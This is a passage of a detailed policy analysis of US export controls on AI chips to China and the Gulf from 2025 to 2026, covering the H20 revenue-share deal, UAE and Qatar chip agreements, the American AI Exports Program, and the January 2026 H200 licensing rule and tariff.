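In August, Bernstein Research expected Nvidia to sell more than $15 billion worth of H20s to China by the end of the year and AMD to sell $800 million worth of its chips, according to a New York Times report relayed by PYMNTS. The government would have received more than $2 billion from those sales, including $1,800 for each H20 sold at about $12,000.

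Two parts of US law made the arrangement doubtful.

#### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down taxes on insurance for export shipments and a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany shipped goods, because these charges fell on the act of exporting. But it upheld a tax on the whole income of a company that was mostly an exporter. The government may also charge a fee for a service if the fee roughly matches the exporter's use of it.

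A 15 percent share of revenue from China is hard to fit into either exception. It would apply only to particular exports and rise with their value. Nvidia would owe $1.8 million on an order of 1,000 chips and $18 million on an order of 10,000, although BIS presumably does much the same work to review either application. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it an ordinary tax under another name and did not expect it to last.

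The government has one plausible defense. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and the chips can go to China without entering the United States, so perhaps they are not "exported from any State." Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, concedes that some court decisions support this argument and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

#### The ban on license fees

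Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes BIS to control exports, "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application. This provision applies wherever the chips are shipped from, so it is probably the stronger objection.

The government could argue that the payment was separate from the licenses. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing policy at BIS under Biden, thought the legal authority was "murky" even if the companies had made side deals outside the licensing process. The ban's phrase "in connection with" is broad, and Trump himself had linked the payment to the licenses when he said he wanted money because he was giving Nvidia a "release" from the restrictions. The Congressional Research Service found no court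 decision interpreting the ban.

Dong adds that only Congress can raise general revenue through taxes, whatever the president calls them. An agency can charge a fee to cover the cost of a service, but Trump described the payment as money for the country.

#### Who could sue

Even if the payment was illegal, it would stay in place until someone with a right to sue challenged it. Nvidia had little reason to do so, because the government could refuse the licenses if a court struck down the payment. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, expected other exporters to sue if such fees became routine.

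Dong argues that many others could bring a case, including cloud companies that would lose Chinese customers and American buyers who would wait longer for chips. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei may have the clearest claim, since the licenses let a stronger competitor back into their market. States that tax Nvidia's profits might also sue, because the payment would reduce those profits. The 2018 act rules out the usual kind of court review of BIS decisions, but Dong thinks a court could hear the case anyway because the fee ban is a clear and specific command.

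#### The administration's answer

The White House did not explain the legal basis for the arrangement in August. On August 12, press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the legality and mechanics were "still being ironed out" by the Commerce Department. She called it "a creative idea and solution" and said it might extend to other companies. Commerce and BIS did not respond to Export Compliance Daily's questions.

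Bessent defended the policy the next day. He said the H20 raised no security concern, so the government was not putting a price on national security (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). He also suggested the arrangement as a model for other industries (Lichtenberg, 2025).

His answer raises a problem for the license requirement. The 2018 act is meant to control exports that could help a foreign military or otherwise harm national security. Unless the H20 posed such a risk, the government had little basis for requiring a license and so nothing to charge for, and a payment would not reduce the risk. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the government should prohibit dangerous sales rather than profit from them. Harrell worried that an agency that wants the money has a reason to approve licenses it should refuse.

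When Nvidia reported its results on August 27, Kress told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent of licensed H20 revenue but had still not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses, so it had no licensed revenue to share. In January 2026 the administration did formalize a charge, a 25 percent import tariff, but for more powerful chips such as the H200.

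### Beijing discourages buyers

On July 31, before BIS had issued a license, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20. It was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or allowed remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

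The regulator had some reason to worry about tracking. In the Diffusion Framework that January, BIS had suggested using timing signals to confirm that chips were still in the data center they were sold to. But this suggestion was not evidence that the H20 contained a secret switch, and Chinese officials had another reason to raise doubts about the chip because they wanted companies to buy Chinese ones.

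According to an August 12 Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), the authorities had also sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using H20s. The notices advised most strongly against using the chips for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. They did not ban the chip outright, so a company could still buy H20s to run a commercial chatbot, though against official advice.

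Beijing's reaction fits poorly with the American explanations for resuming sales. It is odd for a government to bargain for a chip and then tell companies not to use it, although Chinese officials may have wanted the option to buy while limiting how far companies relied on it. The reaction is a more direct problem for the dependence strategy, because private companies had ordered Nvidia's chips but the state could override them, and it had begun to do so within weeks of Lutnick's interview.

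Few sales followed at first. Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by about $4 billion in the quarter that ended in late July. The company sold about $650 million worth of the chips that quarter, all to a customer outside China. By August 27, some Chinese customers had licenses, but none had received chips under them.

Kress left H20 sales to China out of Nvidia's forecast of about $54 billion in revenue for the next quarter. She cited "geopolitical issues" but did not say whether she meant pressure from Beijing or the share of revenue that Washington wanted but had not put in writing. She said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s if those issues eased. At $12,000 each, that would be roughly 170,000 to 420,000 chips, with the combined processing speed of 25,000 to 62,000 H100s. Nvidia was already asking the US government to let it sell Blackwell chips to China.

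## July 2025 onward: promoting exports of complete American AI systems

In May 2025, the Trump administration offered Gulf governments very large numbers of Nvidia's fastest chips while keeping even the slow H20 out of China. Two months later, it set up a general program to help American companies sell chips, models and software to foreign buyers as a single package.

### The Gulf agreements

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates the same week BIS dropped the Diffusion Framework, whose country limits would have covered all three. In Abu Dhabi on May 15, he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data center. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. Ata reports in *UAE, US Presidents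 attend unveiling of phase 1* that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies.

The two governments had also drafted terms under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025). G42 would get 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that wanted to build data centers in the UAE.

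*US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, put G42's share over the life of the deal at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That fits the annual figure, since 300,000 GB300s over three years equal about 1.1 million H100s. Under the framework, G42 could have had at most 320,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE by 2027, and only if BIS had vetted the company.

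One year's imports under the draft would also have roughly filled the first phase of the campus. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 1 gigawatt would run about half a million chips, with no power left for cooling.

The main worry was that Chinese companies would get some of the chips or be able to use them. Giving American companies four-fifths of the chips partly addressed this, because those companies could control who used them, as the framework had intended.

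#### How long the licenses took

Exports under the agreements still required licenses, which came slowly. BIS approved the first, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, in October, after the UAE committed to a "reciprocal" investment in the United States, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by TechInformed. The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects. Fortune (2025) puts the country's annual output at about $540 billion, so the pledge equals more than two and a half years of output.

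The Commerce Department authorized the first large sales to the Gulf's own AI companies on November 19 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is about 133,000 H100-equivalents each, or 2.7 times a middle-group country's three-year allotment for ordinary licenses under the framework, but only about a third of what G42 was to receive for 2025 under the draft.

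Combs (2026), in *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership*, reports that the UAE received its first shipment in June 2026. This presumably means the first delivery to an Emirati buyer, since Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the country under licenses from the Biden administration. The shipment came 13 months after the unveiling in Abu Dhabi. The draft would have let in at least 500,000 chips by then.

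#### Security conditions

The Commerce Department called its security and reporting requirements "rigorous" but did not list them in its statement. G42 has given more detail, saying it runs the chips under a set of compliance measures it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which was approved under BIS guidelines, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" through which American officials could see whether anyone was using its clusters improperly. If the system works as Helberg described, it would address the problem of Chinese companies renting the chips remotely, which physical security can't prevent.

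#### License-free access for named buyers

In July 2026, BIS went further and let certain buyers in the UAE receive AI chips without a license. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave military reasons for the country's better status, citing American-Emirati defense ties and the UAE's support in Operation Epic Fury, the war against Iran. It linked the chip provisions to the May 2025 agreement and noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

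The new access covers only a list of named organizations. Freifeld reported for Reuters that these are the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI. Everyone else still needs a license. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the Emirati government's approved status does not extend to state-owned corporations, and that the two Emirati companies lose their status after 270 days, on April 6, 2027, unless they "become US companies" or BIS decides otherwise. BIS did not define that phrase, which could mean anything from setting up an American headquarters to selling a majority of the shares.

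BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule corrupt and demanded that Lutnick testify. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that the rule contains no evidence that those dealings influenced the decision.

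Four days after BIS announced the UAE rule, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Framework, according to Morgan Lewis. In March, the administration had withdrawn a draft that would have applied the Gulf terms worldwide. It continued to negotiate country by country instead.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for its national AI company, QAI, and 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate there. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers. American companies' share is two-thirds, compared with four-fifths in the UAE draft.

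The department did not say which chips it meant. A limit on the number of chips allows more computing power as chips get faster, unlike the framework's limits, which were set in TPP. If Qatar buys 300,000 GB300s, it gets about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and it would get more by waiting for a later generation. The November 2025 approvals avoided this problem because the department expressed them as equivalents of one particular chip.

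In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the Gulf approvals part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy" and says they set a regulatory precedent. But the precedent is for selling chips to rich governments that can pay in cash and invest in return, and few other countries can do either.

### Executive Order 14320 and the AI Action Plan

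On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an executive order to carry out its main proposal on exports. The plan called on the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, as MeriTalk reports. It also called for tighter controls on adversaries, including ways to verify where advanced chips are and new restrictions on components for chipmaking machines. Nine days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it planned to resume H20 sales to China.

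Executive Order 14320, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, states two aims: to preserve American leadership in AI, and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program and told it to invite proposals from groups of companies, called consortia. A full-stack package has to contain five things:

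1. hardware, such as chips, servers, storage and networking, along with cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labeling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

Each consortium also had to name the countries it wanted to sell to, explain who would build, own and run the data centers, and say what federal help it wanted. It still had to comply with the export controls.

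The order offers selected packages priority access to help that the government already gives exporters. The laws it cites cover programs at three agencies. The Export-Import Bank makes and guarantees loans. The International Development Finance Corporation invests in projects, insures them against political risk and guarantees credit. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies. The order provides no new money, so AI packages compete with exports such as power plants and aircraft for the same budgets.

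### From a request for comments to 33 packages

The Commerce Department launched the program in October 2025 and published a request for comments in the Federal Register. The department asked 28 questions, including whether a country's own leading AI company should be able to join a consortium, whether consortia should be modular, and what difficulties they would have in assembling all five parts. The department received 238 comments.

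The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the detailed rules and was open from April 1 to June 30, 2026. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team whose package American officials can offer to any suitable buyer, so it does not need a customer when it applies. The lead company must be American and cannot be the subsidiary of a foreign one. Other members can be foreign, within limits that differ for each part of the package.

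| Part of the package | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Hardware | US content of at least 51 percent by value normally suffices |
| Data systems, security, applications | No supplier based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern" |
| Models | The owner must be at least 51 percent American |
| Open-weight models | An American-owned company may adapt and support a foreign model instead, but not a Chinese one |

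The countries of concern include China. The department bars Chinese companies from being members, subcontractors or local partners in any part of a package, though it asks consortia to disclose hardware that such companies provide.

#### The 51 percent test

The hardware test is harder to pass than it sounds because the department counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. Nvidia's design work in California may therefore count for little when TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.

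If chips and servers account for 60 percent of the value of a package's hardware, and 20 percent of their value comes from American manufacturing, they contribute 12 percentage points. To reach 51, the consortium would need 39 points from the remaining 40, so nearly all the other hardware would have to be made in the United States.

Meeting the 51 percent threshold does not guarantee acceptance, and the department may still accept a consortium that misses it. This flexibility was sensible, because a strict test might have excluded packages built on the chips the program was meant to promote.

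#### Foreign champions

In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide most of the hardware or the AI model as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in packages for its home country. For instance, a consortium could propose a package for France built on models from the French company Mistral, but it could not use the exception to offer Mistral's models in Germany. The exception accommodates some governments' wish to involve their own companies, while preventing those companies from using American diplomats to expand elsewhere.

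#### What a consortium gets

Designation adds a package to the government's list of export packages. It may also bring introductions to foreign officials, faster review of related export licenses and referrals for federal financing. The department does not guarantee these benefits, and it can support a rival outside the program.

It promised to designate every proposal it found to be in the national interest, without ranking the proposals or limiting their number. Designation was therefore easier to get than it would have been in a competition, but it is also little evidence that a package is better than the alternatives.

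Companies filed 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so the last decisions would have come around mid-September. It named the first 33 packages two months later, on November 16. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence".

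*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the winners. Salesforce, a business software company, offers its cloud platform, its data management software, its own and other companies' AI models, and a system for building AI agents. It already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The call counts cloud services as hardware, so a package like this can qualify without shipping chips abroad.

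The department released the list on the same day as the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access, under which foreigners involved in evasion can face temporary export bans and placement on the bureau's blacklist, the Entity List. The two releases advanced both halves of the Action Plan, export promotion and export control. These goals can conflict, since Malaysia and Brazil are natural markets for an American package, but chip exports to them now require a license unless the buyer is American.

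On November 30, the department opened a second, "on-demand" phase, in which companies can apply for support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

### The market-share theory

The argument for promoting these exports is that foreign governments and companies that buy American chips and models would come to depend on them. Their engineers would learn to use the technology and their software would be built around it, so changing supplier would become expensive. They would therefore keep buying, which would pay for American research and leave Huawei and other Chinese suppliers with fewer customers. In time, Washington would gain influence over the technical standards and policies of countries that rely on American technology. Lutnick used part of this argument to defend selling the H20 to China.

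*Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the program aims to help American companies win business against Chinese rivals. Whether that business brings lasting influence depends mostly on how hard it is for customers to switch away from American systems.

#### Switching chips and models

Moving software from Nvidia's CUDA to another maker's chips is expensive but possible, and the biggest AI developers routinely use other chips. Google trains its models on its own processors, Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips. A small foreign ministry could not make the switch by itself, but it is also unlikely to write CUDA code, and its cloud provider could make the switch for it.

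Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If a buyer replaces its servers after five or six years, a data center that opened in 2026 will need new ones in 2031 or 2032. The buyer will choose American chips again only if the American lead lasts until then, and it might choose them for their quality rather than because it is locked in.

Models are easier to replace. Many companies offer their models through nearly identical interfaces, so a programmer can often switch by changing an address and a model name, then checking that the results are still good. A customer's records, the agents it has built, its staff training and its security approvals tie it to a supplier more than the model does. The applications in a package may therefore make switching harder than the chips do, even though the export debate is mostly about chips.

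#### Chinese models on American chips

Under this theory, countries adopt the AI stack as a unit, but Chinese open-weight models can spread without Chinese hardware. A university in Nairobi, for example, can download weights published by a developer in Hangzhou and run them on Nvidia chips. This requires no export license or sales office.

The UAE, for example, was Washington's most important AI customer in the Gulf and had committed to American chips, but it was still free to use Chinese models. In September 2025, while G42 was waiting for its Nvidia licenses, it and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

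The program's rules keep Chinese models out of the packages, but the call does not require buyers to use only what comes in them. A government could buy an American system for its servers and financing, then install a Chinese model such as Qwen. To prevent that, American companies would have to offer models that are better or cheaper for the buyer's purposes, including open-weight models, which the buyer can download and modify. The call does accept open-weight models.

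This weakens the theory less than it might seem. A country that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips still depends on the United States for its next chips, and Beijing gains little leverage over it because it can't take back weights the country has already downloaded. China still benefits, because developers who adapt its models learn its tools and may prefer its next release. Beijing evidently sees some value in this, since Chinese state media said in October 2026 that Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas, according to Stan.

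#### Do buyers want a bundle?

The 78 applications show that sellers want federal support. Because the department made letters of intent from buyers optional, the applications are not evidence that foreign buyers want all five parts from one team.

A bundle would be most useful to a government with money but few engineers, which might struggle to combine servers, models and security from separate suppliers. It could also suit a poorer country that needs a loan, since the US government can help finance the bundle and China often finances its own exports. The Gulf deals don't test either case, because G42 can pay for its chips, runs its own cloud company and helps develop models. It mainly wanted hardware from Washington.

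The program has also moved away from the complete bundle. The call lets buyers take only some parts of a package and allows leading foreign companies to take part, and the on-demand phase drops the full-stack requirement for single deals. These changes should make the program more useful, because a company that sells only chips or only hospital software no longer has to find four kinds of partner before the government will help. They also suggest that the original idea did not match the way many customers buy.

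*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) objects that the program could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway, and argues that the government should run it as economic statecraft. Salesforce's long list of existing government customers lends some support to that worry. The department partly anticipated the problem. It said it would generally favor markets where American help could change a buyer's choice between American technology and that of a country of concern, but it did not make this a requirement.

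#### Influence before and after the sale

In the Gulf, however, Washington obtained concessions because it could still refuse to supply chips. Under Biden, G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get American chips, and the UAE later promised investment and monitoring for the same reason. Once Washington has delivered the chips, it can withhold only replacements, repairs and later generations.

BIS keeps more leverage when American companies operate the data centers and rent out the chips, or when its approvals expire, as G42's does. But a buyer whose supply depends on an April 2027 deadline, or that watched Washington stop and restart H20 sales within three months, has a reason to look for a second supplier. That reason grows each time the government uses its leverage, though it matters less while Huawei has few good chips to export.

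### What counts as success

The executive order sets no target for judging the program, such as how far dependence on Chinese AI should fall, in which countries or by when. In its 28 questions, the department asked how to choose among proposals but not how to tell later whether the program had worked. Its criteria for designation are whether a proposal follows the rules, advances the order's aims and is secure.

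The Commerce Department generally measures its help to exporters by the value of the contracts they win. *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with $383 billion in deals since January 20, 2025, more than five times the $73.4 billion for the same period under Biden. The total covers all industries and does not show how many of these sales the companies would have made without help.

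It would also be a poor measure of progress toward the order's second aim. If a government buys $1 billion worth of Nvidia servers through the program and uses them to run Qwen, the department could record $1 billion in exports, even if the buyer had switched to Qwen from an American model.

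## December 2025: H200 sales to China are allowed

The program to export American AI systems excluded China, and Washington was still deciding chip by chip what Nvidia could sell there. The H20 licenses of August 2025 had led to very few sales because Beijing discouraged companies from using the chip, with only about $50 million worth sold in the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia wanted permission to sell a better chip, and on December 8 Trump announced that it could sell the much faster H200.

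### The debate over a reduced Blackwell chip

Nvidia had first hoped to sell China a Blackwell chip. At the August 11 press conference where he described the 15 percent payment, Trump said he might accept a version with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Nvidia was already developing one, called the B30A. Its best Blackwell chip, the B300, joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. The B30A would have used only one piece, giving it half the B300's speed and memory.

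The B30A, which is half a B300, would have a TPP of about 30,000 by the method BIS uses, nearly twice the H200's. Part of that advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200's hardware does not support. At 16 bits, the B30A would still be about 25 percent faster. A buyer could also match the computing power of one B300 with two B30As, though this would take more money and electricity.

In late October, on his way to South Korea, Trump told reporters that he expected to discuss Blackwell with Xi Jinping. His secretary of state, trade representative and commerce secretary advised against it, according to the Wall Street Journal. After meeting Xi in Busan on October 30, Trump said they had talked about chips but not about Blackwell. A few days later he said in a television interview that China could not have the most advanced chips. The White House then told other agencies that it would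 not allow B30A sales either, The Information reported.

### The truce agreed in Busan

The two leaders met after another round of trade retaliation. In late September, BIS had extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. On October 9, China announced rare-earth controls that covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

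In Busan, the United States agreed to suspend the new ownership rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and to halve a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans.

The terms the White House published did not mention AI chips, but Reuters connects the H200 decision to the talks. In *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, Reuters describes a licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing and reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. The sequence fits a concession to keep the truce going and successful lobbying equally well. No official has identified anything China gave in return for the H200.

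### The announcement of December 8

Trump announced the decision on social media, writing that he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively. Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and 25 percent would go to the US government. The same approach would apply to AMD and other American companies. The deal did not include Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

Trump gave mostly economic reasons for allowing the sales. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, he said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

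On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and elsewhere. The federal prosecutor in the case called such chips "the building blocks of AI superiority."

### What officials concluded about Huawei

The day after the announcement, Bloomberg reported a reason for the decision that Trump had not given in public. A person familiar with the deliberations said officials had concluded that H200 sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. They had considered options from no exports to flooding the Chinese market, and chose one they thought would keep American buyers about 18 months ahead.

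The government has not published this assessment. According to Bloomberg's source, it found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performs about as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of Blackwell chips, and that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year.

The comparison of systems is accurate as far as it goes. These figures are from a SemiAnalysis study of April 2025.

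| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW |

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's because it has more than five times as many chips. It uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation, but that may not matter much because China has plenty of electricity. The number of chips does matter. Each Ascend 910C is less than a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, so Huawei has to make about three times as many chips to supply the same computing power.

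The finding about systems therefore depends on the finding about volume. If Huawei could make several million 910Cs in a year, it could supply Chinese laboratories with many CloudMatrix systems, and American chips would add fairly little. With 200,000 chips, it could build about 520 systems, assuming every chip worked and none went to other uses. Bloomberg's source did not explain how officials reached an estimate so much higher than Kessler's from six months earlier.

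### The H200 beside the H20 and the Ascend 910C

The last column shows how many times per second each chip can read a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, which limits how fast the chip can generate text.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 57 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 46 |
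| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 |

For a Chinese company that already had H20s, the H200 would improve training the most, because it calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads its memory only 20 percent faster. Its larger memory also helps a company serve many people at once. With the model loaded, an H200 has 71 gigabytes left, enough for about 21 conversations of 10,000 tokens, compared with seven on an H20.

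Huawei's 910C has 79 percent of the H200's speed on paper, but Lewis estimates that it achieves only 60 percent of an H100's performance in use, and an H100 calculates as fast as an H200. The H200 also has the advantage of running CUDA.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Import limits account for some of the increase, but few companies would pay so much for a chip from 2024 if they could easily get a domestic one that was as good.

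### The rule of January 2026

BIS put the decision into a regulation on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. A seller still needs a license for every sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews applications, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips that meet both of these limits:

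- a TPP of less than 21,000;
- a memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

BIS named two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently set the limits just above those figures. The B30A would have met the bandwidth limit but exceeded the TPP limit. BIS also required that a chip already be on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to qualify.

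#### The 50 percent limit

An exporter must certify that its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has delivered 2 million H200s to American buyers, it can send up to 1 million to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the limit in terms of total TPP, which is equivalent for a single model of chip.

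A chip made only for China would have a limit of zero because it would have no American sales. This gives Nvidia a reason to sell China the same chips it sells elsewhere, rather than versions made for China like the A800, H800 and H20.

The limit restrains sales less than it seems to because it counts past American purchases, and American companies bought very large numbers of H200s in 2024 and 2025. China can receive half as many H200s as those companies bought, even if they now buy Blackwell chips instead.

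#### Supply for American customers

Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes, so making more H200s could well take capacity from Blackwell. The certification is much easier to give for chips that Nvidia has already made.

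Senators had proposed something similar in the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left that bill out of the annual defense act in December. BIS adopted part of the idea a month later but relies on sellers' own certifications, which it says it will routinely check.

#### Testing and customers

Before export, a U.S.-based laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test the chips in the United States. It may test a sample from each batch, and it confirms the chip's speed, memory and links. This testing would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip than the license allowed, but it does not control what the buyer does with the chip afterward.

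Under the conditions on customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network. The exporter must list remote users in eight countries, including Russia, Iran and China, and describe the buyer's physical security. According to Mayer Brown, a customer offering AI as a service must also promise not to transfer model weights without disclosing it. Military uses remain forbidden.

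These are sensible questions, but the answers come from companies inside China, where American officials have little ability to inspect data centers. A Chinese company could pass every check and later comply with a request from its government that it cannot legally refuse.

#### Why chips must come through the United States

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if a seller ships them to China from another country (Covington, 2026). It also presumes denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. ByteDance therefore has a fair chance of approval if it applies to receive H200s in Beijing, but an application for its data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

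That is hard to explain on security grounds, since American officials can inspect a Malaysian data center more easily than a Chinese one. It makes more sense as a way to collect money.

#### The reasons BIS gave

BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is a low standard, because China could multiply its computing power several times and still remain behind. BIS did not estimate how much the sales would add to China's computing power, and it did not mention Huawei in its explanation of the rule.

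In a 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, Kessler said export controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. He did not specify which changes. The rule has no schedule for raising the limits as chips improve and no condition that would lower them.

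### How an import tariff taxes an export

On January 14, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain AI chips. The proclamation, published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), does not mention sales to China. Together with the BIS rule, it works like this:

1. TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan.
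2. Nvidia brings it into the United States and pays 25 percent of its value.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the batch.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under a license.

Reuters reported a price of $27,000 per chip in December 2025. The tariff would be about $6,750 per chip if customs officers used that selling price as the chip's value. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen would avoid the tariff, but BIS would review the license application with a presumption of denial.

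American buyers do not pay the duty, because the proclamation exempts chips for use in US data centers, research, startups, consumer products and the public sector, among other purposes. It also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can usually claim when they export goods on which they have paid duty. Without that provision, Nvidia could have claimed a refund once the chips were exported to China.

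Mayer Brown lists the two narrow ranges of chips that the tariff covers. The first is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The second is a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200, which includes the MI325X. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, but its bandwidth of 3,350 puts it outside both ranges. Nvidia could apparently send licensed H100s to China by the same route without paying the tariff, though it has mostly stopped making them.

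The arrangement has a firmer legal basis than the 15 percent payment of August, which critics attacked as an export tax and an illegal license fee. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump based his finding on American dependence on foreign factories, since the country fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. That is a real concern, but it has little to do with the chips subject to the tariff, which enter the country because BIS requires it and leave soon afterward. Importers who resell covered chips to customers in allied countries also have to pay the tariff.

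### What large H200 sales would add to Chinese computing power

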